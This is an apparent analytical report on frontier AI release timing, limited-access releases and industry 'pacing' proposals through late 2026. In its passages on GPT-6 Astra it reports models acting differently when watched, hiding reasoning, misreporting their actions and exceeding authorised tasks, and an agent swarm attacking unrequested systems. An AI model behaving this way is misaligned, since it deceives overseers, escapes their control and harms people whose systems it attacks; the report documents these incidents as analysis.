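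Limited access can also make a single company's choice less all-or-nothing, since it can learn about risks and earn some money from partners before a wider release. Qi expects companies to shorten this stage as the first mover's advantage grows, because they would lose more of the market with each extra week.

Companies can also choose how much of a model to share. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) studies laboratories that care about their position relative to their best competitor. Opening a model brings in outside help but also helps rivals. If a laboratory that is far behind opens its model and gains 3 points while the leader gains 1 from it, the gap narrows by 2 points. If the leader opens its model and gains 3 points while the runner-up gains 5, its lead shrinks by 2 points. Laboratories that are behind therefore often have more reason to open their models than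 the leader does.

Mladenovic and colleagues prove that if laboratories can open their models partly, there is always an equilibrium in which no laboratory chooses at random. A forecast of release timing therefore has to specify the kind of access, because the same competition could lead a company to give partners a model in March, sell the public access to it in June and never let anyone download it.

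## What pattern do actual release decisions follow?

Since September 2024, AI companies have set a new capability record every seven or eight weeks on average. During that period, companies also rushed a launch, held back a release for four months and cancelled a model. Most of these decisions changed little besides a release date. The clearest lasting change is in who gets a new model first.

### How regular the records are

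Epoch AI's September 2026 table lists 13 record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The 12 gaps between them range from 16 to 104 days, with an average of 53 and a median of 52. If records came at random at the same average rate, the shortest of 12 gaps would typically be about 4 days and the longest about 164. The actual gaps are more even, but predicting each record 53 days after the last would still have been wrong by more than a month for three of the 12 gaps.

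Two later models extend the count. Anthropic made Claude Fable 5.1 generally available on 1 September 2026, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra two days later, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Epoch AI's *Jaeho Lee*, a page listing that researcher's work, gives their scores as 164 and 166, respectively. Astra clearly set a record. Fable 5.1 may have held the record for two days, but its score is so close to Fable 5's that rounding could determine whether it did.

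| Records counted | Gaps | Average | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 up to June 2026 | 12 | 53 days | 52 days | 16–104 days |
| The 13 and Astra | 13 | 55 days | 55 days | 16–104 days |
| The 13, Fable 5.1 and Astra | 14 | 52 days | 52 days | 2–104 days |
| Up to June 2026, only gains of at least 1 point | 9 | 65 days | 56 days | 16–113 days |

The new models hardly change the average, but ignoring tiny gains adds almost two weeks to it. GPT-5 Pro, for example, set a record by beating GPT-5 by 0.3 points.

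The list of records can also change when Epoch AI recalculates its scores. In Epoch AI's table from early July 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro led Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0, so Fable 5 had not set a record. On those scores, the wait for a new record began in April and might have lasted more than four months.

Other indexes can disagree about who leads. When OpenAI launched Astra, the testing company Artificial Analysis scored it at 61 and Fable 5.1 at 66. Within about a week, Artificial Analysis had changed its set of tests twice and both models scored 53, as TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports. Neither model's developer had released anything new in that time.

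### Why the industry looks more regular than its companies

The rhythm does not seem to come from any single company, although OpenAI set ten of the 13 records. OpenAI's records came 55 to 65 days apart from April 2025 to February 2026, but the next two came after 28 and 49 days, and the one after that, Astra, came after 133. Google's two records were 232 days apart, and Anthropic had none before June 2026.

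The rhythm of new records would have looked much the same without OpenAI's models. With those models removed from Epoch AI's table, DeepSeek, Anthropic, Google and xAI would have set 11 records between January 2025 and June 2026, with gaps averaging about 50 days and ranging from 12 to 82. These companies might have chosen other release dates without OpenAI to compete with. Several companies are so close to the frontier that if one is late, another usually sets a record soon.

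Counting all companies together also makes the yearly total steadier. Suppose six companies each release a potential record-setter every 300 days on average, at random times. One company would release 1.2 a year, give or take 1.1, while all six together would release 7.3, give or take 2.7. The typical variation falls from about 90 percent of the average to 37 percent, even though each company's timing is as irregular as before. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that the industry will set several records next year but have little idea when Google will set one.

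The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* gives a similar figure for a longer period. From February 2024 to mid-2026, the lead on Epoch AI's index changed 17 times, and a model typically led for about seven weeks.

But frequent records don't necessarily mean fast progress. In spring 2024, three records in a row came 37 days apart on average and added about 1.2 points each. The 12 records after o1-mini came 53 days apart and added 2.2 points each.

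A new model name is an even poorer guide to progress. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 5 points more than Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.7 scored only 1 point more than Opus 4.6. GPT-5.1 scored slightly less than GPT-5. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes OpenAI as releasing models at breakneck speed in September 2026, when it followed Astra with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna within three weeks. Companies often sell several sizes of model under one version number, so several new names can come from a single advance.

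### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, in February 2019, but published only a small version because it feared people would misuse the full one. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director and now the head of Anthropic, argued that the world needed time to prepare, according to *Mythical monster* (2026). OpenAI published larger versions over the following months and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November. By then, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, had published their own model of the same size.

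The decision delayed access to the full model by about nine months, though the students' version was available after about six. It didn't visibly slow OpenAI's research, and the company announced GPT-3, which was over 100 times as large, the next year. *Mythical monster* points out that much more powerful models have since come out without causing disaster. That suggests OpenAI overestimated the danger, though it had less evidence in 2019.

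GPT-2 may have had more effect on OpenAI's own release practices. The company offered GPT-3 only through its own servers, and it didn't publish another open-weight language model until gpt-oss in August 2025. Holding back GPT-2 may have made it easier to justify withholding later models. But OpenAI also needed income to pay for larger models, and it could charge for access only if customers couldn't download them. It would probably have stopped publishing its best models anyway.

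### Anthropic's unreleased model and ChatGPT

Anthropic says it trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The Indian Express reports that METR's November 2026 assessment lists an Anthropic model called "Unreleased 2022", which may be the same model but has no public score.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it became popular very quickly. Google and Anthropic opened their own chatbots to outsiders the following March, Anthropic on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model. Even Claude 2, released that July, scored about 7 points lower than GPT-4.

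This is the delay most likely to have changed market shares for years. Epoch AI reports that in surveys from March and April 2026, Claude's usage rose by over 40 percent but remained far behind ChatGPT's. That fits the pattern in which early customers stay and attract others. But nobody knows whether Claude would have caught on in 2022. Anthropic was a small company with little computing power to serve millions of users, and GPT-4 might have taken its customers within months.

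Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back probably mattered less for the industry as a whole. If Anthropic had released Claude in the summer of 2022 and people had liked it, the rush to build chatbots could have started a few months sooner, with a different company in the lead. If people had ignored it, ChatGPT could still have started the rush in November.

### OpenAI's "code red"

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 13 November 2025. Five days later Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 3.4 points more and took the record, and Anthropic followed with Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by declaring an internal "code red" and fast-tracking a model codenamed Garlic. OpenAI released it as GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The Pro version scored 155.1, which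 was 2 points more than Gemini 3 Pro and ended Google's 23-day hold on the record.

The release dates show little sign of hurry. GPT-5.2 Pro came out 65 days after OpenAI's previous record, a slightly longer gap than usual for the company that year. OpenAI hasn't published its original planned date, so outsiders can't tell how much time the code red saved. If OpenAI had rushed the model out and set back the next one, a long gap might have followed, but its next record came 56 days later. The code red therefore seems to have changed the timing of one release at most.

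That next record, GPT-5.3 Codex, came out on 5 February 2026, the same day as Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The shared date could easily have been a coincidence, although it looks like a deliberate clash. Epoch AI's table lists OpenAI releases on six different days from January to August 2026 and Anthropic releases on seven. If both companies had picked their dates at random from the weekdays in that period, the chance of at least one shared date would have been about one in five.

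### Mythos and limited access

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos, which was probably better than any model its rivals were selling. The table shows what happened in 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Anthropic begins holding Mythos back, by Amodei's account |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and gives selected partners access |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 to the public |
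| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 with limited access |
| 12 June | Anthropic takes both models offline after a US government order |
| 1 July | Anthropic begins restoring Fable 5 to the public |
| 6 October | Anthropic expands limited access into a programme with three tiers |

Anthropic said it restricted access to Mythos because the model was too good at hacking. Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The programmer Simon Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). Carvão called it a departure from how companies had released their closed frontier models until then (Carvão, 2026, *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*). But Mythos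 was also large and expensive to run, which would have been a commercial reason to start with a few customers.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI, sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and that its release didn't cause a catastrophe. Restricting Mythos Preview may therefore have been unnecessary, or the partners may have repaired the most dangerous flaws first. But their 16-day head start was shorter than the roughly nine weeks that Landolt and colleagues assumed customers take to install a repair.

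In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" because of the hold, according to the newsletter Tech Trenches, which is highly critical of the company. The scores make this plausible. If Mythos was about as capable overall as GPT-5.5 Pro, a public release in the middle of February would have put Anthropic in front for roughly two months. By the time Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it led GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points in one version of Epoch AI's table and had no lead in another. But we can't infer Anthropic's motives from the scores, and there are no public figures for the customers it lost by waiting.

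The government order caused a further delay. The Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, so Anthropic cut off access for everyone. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that Amazon and other companies had warned the department that users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic said the order was based on a misunderstanding, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

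Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, but Epoch AI's table still dates its record from 9 June. The government's order had little effect on later release dates. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 on the day the government lifted the controls, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 nine days later. But the order showed that a government could withdraw a frontier model within days of its launch, and companies now have to consider that possibility when planning releases.

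The hold had a more lasting effect on what Anthropic sells. According to WaveSpeedAI, a software vendor, Anthropic said in April that it didn't plan to make Mythos Preview generally available but wanted users to eventually be able to deploy similar models safely. Anthropic now sells essentially one model under two names. According to mythos.one, Fable 5.1 refuses dangerous requests about hacking and biology or passes them to a weaker Opus model, while Mythos 5.1 answers more of them for approved users. Anthropic can therefore release most of a model's abilities to everyone and restrict the rest.

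Limited access has also outlasted the model that prompted it. The October programme described by Anthropic (2026) lets security teams apply for one of three levels of access and covers new models as they come out. Similarly, only approved security customers can use OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

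This looks like a new custom, at least for hacking, but Anthropic's choice may not have caused OpenAI's, since any company with a model that good at finding flaws would have had reason to restrict it. If companies use the same tiers for other risks, or keep them after open-weight models with similar skills become common, the original danger can't fully explain the custom. Open-weight models are already quite good at hacking. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported using one, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, to turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

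### OpenAI's pause and its cancelled model

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI found that the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra was extremely good at hacking. It paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and do more safety tests, according to Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host who argues for slowing AI down. Outside testers found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. They told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI still released it.

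The pause had no visible effect on the scores. At 14 points a year, three lost weeks amount to about 0.8 points. Epoch AI's trend line predicted a record of 165.3 for the day of Astra's launch, with a 90 percent range of 162 to 171. Astra scored 166 on a newer version of the scale that gives scores about a point higher, so it was almost exactly on the trend. If the paused run was for a later model, the effect might appear there instead, but it would be just as hard to see.

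The delay may have affected OpenAI's position relative to its rivals more than its progress. Those rivals kept releasing models, including Anthropic's Opus 5 in July and Fable 5.1 two days before Astra. Astra still took the lead on Epoch AI's index when it came out, so the pause of a few weeks seems to have shortened OpenAI's time at the top by a few weeks at most.

OpenAI made a more drastic decision when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It confirmed the cancellation on 28 September. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety tests and did not always report accurately what it had done. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety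 systems, said the model was less lazy but fell short on staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI hasn't published enough detail for outsiders to judge how serious the problems were.

OpenAI released an improved model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 17 to 47 days after the cancelled model would have come out, depending on its planned date in October. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in the meantime, on 9 November. But OpenAI scored its new model 5.5 percentage points above Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, at about a twentieth of the estimated cost per task, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

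So the cancellation didn't leave OpenAI obviously behind. It may have done little harm because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and still had a leading model to sell. A company that had fallen behind, as OpenAI had before its code red, would have lost more by cancelling. Whether the decision becomes a custom depends on what OpenAI does the next time a model fails its tests while a rival is ahead.

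## Can the industry move to a slower pace and stay there?

In the autumn of 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies said that they should slow down, but only OpenAI and Anthropic are known to have delayed any training. Neither has bound itself to do so again, and their rivals kept releasing models. Supporters of a slowdown use the term "pacing" for deliberately slowing the improvement of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. But a company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals.

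### From a staff petition to a White House accord

In late July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They also wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

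The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so some of the people who set the pace were saying they couldn't safely change it alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would help create common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. When companies could settle on either waiting or racing, each one's choice depends on what it expects the others to do. A public statement can change those expectations even if it doesn't change what any company would earn by waiting or racing.

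Ghaffary and Metz report in *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff* that by 11 September Altman had told OpenAI's staff that the company might slow down, perhaps with other laboratories, though some might refuse. The next day, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the whole internet.

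Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. Amodei argued that a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

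Altman agreed but said that pacing doesn't mean stopping. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that he thought companies could start without new laws or an exemption from competition law. OpenAI had begun writing a "safety case", an argument that a training run is safe, before runs that it expects to make a model much more capable. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, also backed Amodei's call, according to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*. When signing the July statement, a Google scientist noted that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already supported having the ability to slow down. President Trump rejected the idea, saying that the United States had to stay ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins."

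On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a one-page accord at the White House. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company is to have internal safety controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee that oversees all three. None of these measures limits how fast a company may improve its models. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no one can enforce it in court. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

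### What Anthropic did in November

On 5 November, in the middle of this debate, METR published its finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress accelerated by AI, which the company meets if it either observes or expects such a speed-up. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not what it had observed from current models.

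A company that waits for a measurement before it acts will always act late. METR's assessment took eleven weeks, and at 29 points a year Anthropic's models would have gained about 6 points in that time. Acting on an expectation avoids this delay, but outsiders can't check an expectation as they can check a measurement, so Anthropic has a lot of freedom to decide when it has met its own threshold.

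*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) described several voluntary steps and proposed laws that would go further. The table combines accounts from The Straits Times (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*) and Diario TI (*Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*).

| Stage | Anthropic's own step | Proposed law |
|---|---|---|
| Training the next model | Start of pretraining moved from November to January, at least six weeks | A regulator could block models above a capability threshold unless safety had improved to match |
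| Using a new model for capability research | 14-day wait | Wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend |
| Releasing a model | General release of new frontier models on hold | Compulsory tests, with power to block a release |
| Outside scrutiny | Evaluators embedded in the company | The same at every frontier company |

Anthropic will keep the hold on releases until it is better at detecting misuse, and will extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by January. It said no incident prompted the delay. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, plans to move over 100 more, and has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei presents all these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

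WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. At Anthropic's recent pace, six weeks of progress is about 3.3 points on the company's own scale, but the actual loss should be smaller because staff can keep improving existing models.

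### How much a waiting period slows research

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running out of control. How much the waiting period slows research depends on what researchers can do in the meantime. They lose only the extra help the new model would have given if they can keep working with the previous one, unless their next piece of work needs the new model, in which case it is delayed for the whole period.

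The table shows the results for both cases. The first assumes that help from AI doubles the pace of research every year, and the second assumes that each new model takes three months to build.

| Wait | Research continues with the older model | Research stops until the wait ends |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3% slower at first | 13% slower |
| 60 days | 11% slower at first | 40% slower |
| 90 days | 16% slower at first | 50% slower |

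Anthropic's staff keep their older models, so the actual slowdown from its 14-day wait is probably close to 3 percent. The waits would matter more if AI made training much quicker. Ord showed that self-improvement can't run away to infinity unless the time between generations shrinks towards zero, and a compulsory wait prevents that. With a 90-day wait, a company could go through at most four generations a year, even if training took no time. If each generation doubled software efficiency, that would allow a 16-fold gain. A 14-day wait would allow 26 generations and a gain of about 67 million-fold, so it would set no practical limit.

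The rule's limits are also unclear. It covers only models that advance the frontier, so a company could improve its models in steps too small to count. Safety research is exempt, and Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work and what counts as capability work. Some work serves both purposes, such as a tool that finds errors in training code.

### Who would notice a broken promise?

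Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining, and nobody outside will see the run begin. Anthropic's October share filing had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, listing it among the risks to investors. That helps Anthropic's case a little, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, and even Tech Trenches believes there was some real change to the schedule.

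Embedded evaluators could provide better evidence. Since October, six METR employees have had Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can dispute redactions publicly. Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs the company's approval.

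Critics doubt that this is enough. Anthropic chooses its own evaluators. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory, and that banks, which Anthropic uses as its comparison, get whole teams of resident examiners. thezvi praises Anthropic and OpenAI for promising employee-like access but thinks neither has fully delivered it, because both have trade secrets to protect. These are serious objections to relying on evaluators to judge whether a model is safe, but checking the pace should be easier. A large training run occupies many chips for months, so even a small team with the right access could probably tell whether one had started.

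Quick detection can make it worthwhile for companies to keep a promise to go slowly. Suppose two companies each earn 6 a quarter if both go slowly and 4 if both race. A company that races alone earns 7 and leaves its rival with 1. In any single quarter, each earns more by racing, whatever the other does. But because the choice repeats every quarter, each can promise to go slowly until it catches the other racing, and to race from then on. If each values a quarter's earnings 10 percent less than those of the quarter before, both will keep the promise as long as they would catch a cheat within ten quarters. If racing alone earns 10 instead of 7, they have to catch a cheat within three. A laboratory whose AI research had begun to speed itself up might gain far more than that from a head start, which would leave very little time to detect cheating.

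The companies would also need to agree on what to measure. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose that a model should pass successive capability thresholds only with sufficient safeguards. They would base these thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text. OpenAI has decided to publish its own perplexity figures, and Amodei welcomed this as a step towards a common measure. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. The proposal also does not specify who would check the figures or what would happen to a company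 that broke the rules.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic had earlier pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. In June, Tech Trenches dismissed this as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because one of the rivals would never slow down. A company might likewise keep a safeguard but reserve the right to relax it if a competitor relaxes its own.

Such clauses can spread a single failure through the whole industry. Suppose five companies have the same safeguard, and each has a 10 percent chance every year of dropping it for reasons of its own. Without the clause, each company has a 73 percent chance of keeping the safeguard for three years, so three or four of the five would typically keep it. If all five have the clause and use it, they all drop the safeguard once one does, and the chance that any company still has it after three years is only 21 percent.

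Yet a company that promised to go slowly whatever its rivals did would give them no reason to join it. In the example with quarterly earnings, the threat to race in return keeps both companies from breaking the agreement. The clause does least damage if a company invokes it only after an evaluator has confirmed that a rival broke its promise, and if the company restores the safeguard once the rival has done so. Otherwise a rumour could end the agreement.

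The delay that Anthropic announced in November doesn't depend on its rivals, but it lasts only until Anthropic is satisfied. The company has competitive reasons to be satisfied soon. This is what the leading companies did between the two essays:

| Date | Steps towards pacing | New models |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei's first essay | |
| 22 September | | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 29 September | White House accord | |
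| 15 October | Anthropic announces METR's embedded team | Google begins its Gemini 4 releases in mid-October |
| 9 November | | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 |
| 17 November | | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 18 November | | Gemini 4 Neon, Google's fourth Gemini 4 model |
| 30 November | Amodei's second essay and OpenAI's proposal | |

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Anthropic's plan, contrasts it with Google's run of releases. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. In August, while OpenAI was holding back its largest planned training run, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* described Meta as speeding up. OpenAI later said that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it was making safety decisions without knowing whether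 other laboratories had comparable standards.

These releases don't prove that pacing has failed, because the companies had started training the models months earlier. A model whose pretraining begins in January is very unlikely to reach customers before spring 2027. Even then, the industry's record might look normal if Anthropic were the only company that had waited.

### When rivals don't believe a warning

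A slowdown could also begin if one laboratory found something dangerous and warned the others to stop. Its rivals would have reason to be suspicious, since a false warning would slow them down too.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new training method is dangerous. A laboratory that finds a danger always warns the others. If it finds none, it still issues a warning with probability f, in the hope of slowing its rivals. When the rivals hear a warning, the chance that the danger is real is:

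0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × f)

A warning is certain to be true if the laboratory never bluffs, but the chance falls to 18 percent if it bluffs half the time. If rivals stop only when they think the danger is more likely real than not, they will ignore every warning, including true ones, once they suspect the laboratory of bluffing more than one time in nine. The laboratories could therefore fail to act on a true warning even if all of them want to avoid a disaster.

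A warning is more believable if giving it requires a sacrifice. A laboratory that stops its own training has less reason to bluff, which is one argument for Anthropic going first. But Anthropic's sacrifice isn't obvious to everyone, and it is harder to see because its shares closed almost 16 percent higher on the day of the second essay. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay.

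The laboratory could instead show its evidence, but the evidence most likely to convince a rival may be what the laboratory least wants that rival to see, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment suggest. An evaluator working inside both companies could confirm a warning without sharing the details, if both companies trusted the evaluator.

### The race between states

If Trump is right that whoever wins AI wins, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, and a promise to slow down won't hold unless each can quickly punish the other for breaking it. The incentives change if both governments believe that an uncontrollable system would also harm the country that built it. Each might then prefer to go slowly as long as the other did. They could still end up racing, but only out of distrust, which inspections could reduce.

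Amodei's position lies between the two. He rejects a full pause because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, but thinks the United States has room to slow down somewhat, even though its models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies cut their pace by a quarter and Chinese companies kept theirs, a seven-month lead, the average since 2023 according to Epoch AI, would last 28 months. If American companies halved their pace, it would last 14 months. The lead would last longer if Chinese companies depended heavily on learning from American models, because a follower that only copies slows down along with the leader.

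Amodei wants to protect the American lead through tight controls on chip exports, stronger protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These steps would give the United States more time, but they also give China less reason to see a slowdown as a shared project. thezvi thinks the American lead leaves even more room for caution, and wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every country joined it.

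In September, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. The hotline would require much less trust than a limit on training, because neither country has to slow down to report an accident. It could also give each side some evidence of whether the other's reports are true.

### What the law will require in 2027

Three American states will have frontier AI laws in force by January 2027, and Anthropic supported all three, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) covers the California and New York laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to frontier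 developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

These duties are to publish, report and submit to audits. They don't include a minimum wait before training or release, so they will mostly affect timing indirectly. For example, a company that has to report incidents within days may test for longer to avoid them. The fines alone are unlikely to change many release dates. The maximum fine for a first violation in New York is $1 million, about what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Compulsory reports and audits could still make promises easier to check, though thezvi worries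 that companies can game such paperwork, and points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law while keeping a separate policy of its own.

Amodei's proposed federal law would directly affect timing and let states go further. It would also cover models that companies use only internally, which the White House accord does not explicitly cover, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The president has shown little support for the proposed law. On 19 November, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

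Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, thinks such a law would favour the leading companies, because the laboratories it targets can afford enough lawyers to write the rules themselves and shut out everyone else. Le Pogam also objects that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who could switch it off. The objection about favouring leading companies is weaker for small companies, because the framework that Anthropic published in June would apply only to developers that train a model with more than 10^25 calculations and also either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

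It is stronger for a company trying to catch up. If every laboratory halved its pace, a rival that needed six months to reach the leader's present level would need twelve, and the leader would have twice as long to sell the better model. A threshold based on compute can also miss an important newcomer. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took less than half the compute of Anthropic's proposed minimum. Anthropic wants to eventually replace the compute threshold with one based on capability.

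Other critics think Amodei asks for far too little. US representative Greg Casar and senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports. If full recursive self-improvement is close, a delay of six weeks is small compared with the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain. But a ban would need much stronger checks than a delay, because a company that secretly broke it would be the only one building such AI.

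## When do forecasts that assume a steady trend fail?

A forecast that extends a trend fails if the pace changes, if the measure stops working or if companies change what they release. A deliberate slowdown, like the one Anthropic announced in November 2026, could cause this. But in most recent failures, forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, often because they had extended an older, slower trend or chosen a rate between the old trend and the new one.

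### A forecast that lasted a few weeks

When Ajeya Cotra published predictions for 2026 on 14 January of that year, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because the trend might have sped up, Cotra raised the forecast to 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40.

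METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early February. Going from 5 hours to 24 takes 2.3 doublings, and Opus 4.6 had covered 1.3 of them with almost eleven months left. Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the forecast already felt "much too conservative", and guessed that the true figure in December would be over 100 hours. METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. But its suite had 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

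Most of the difference between Cotra's two forecasts comes from the choice of which trend to extend. In METR's revised figures, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, and Anthropic released it 402 days before the end of 2026. If horizons double every 196 days, METR's original long-run estimate, they reach 22 hours by then. A doubling time of 131 days gives 45 hours, and 89 days, METR's revised estimate for the period since 2024, gives 122 hours. All three calculations assume a perfectly steady trend. METR published its faster estimates later in January, after Cotra had made the first forecast.

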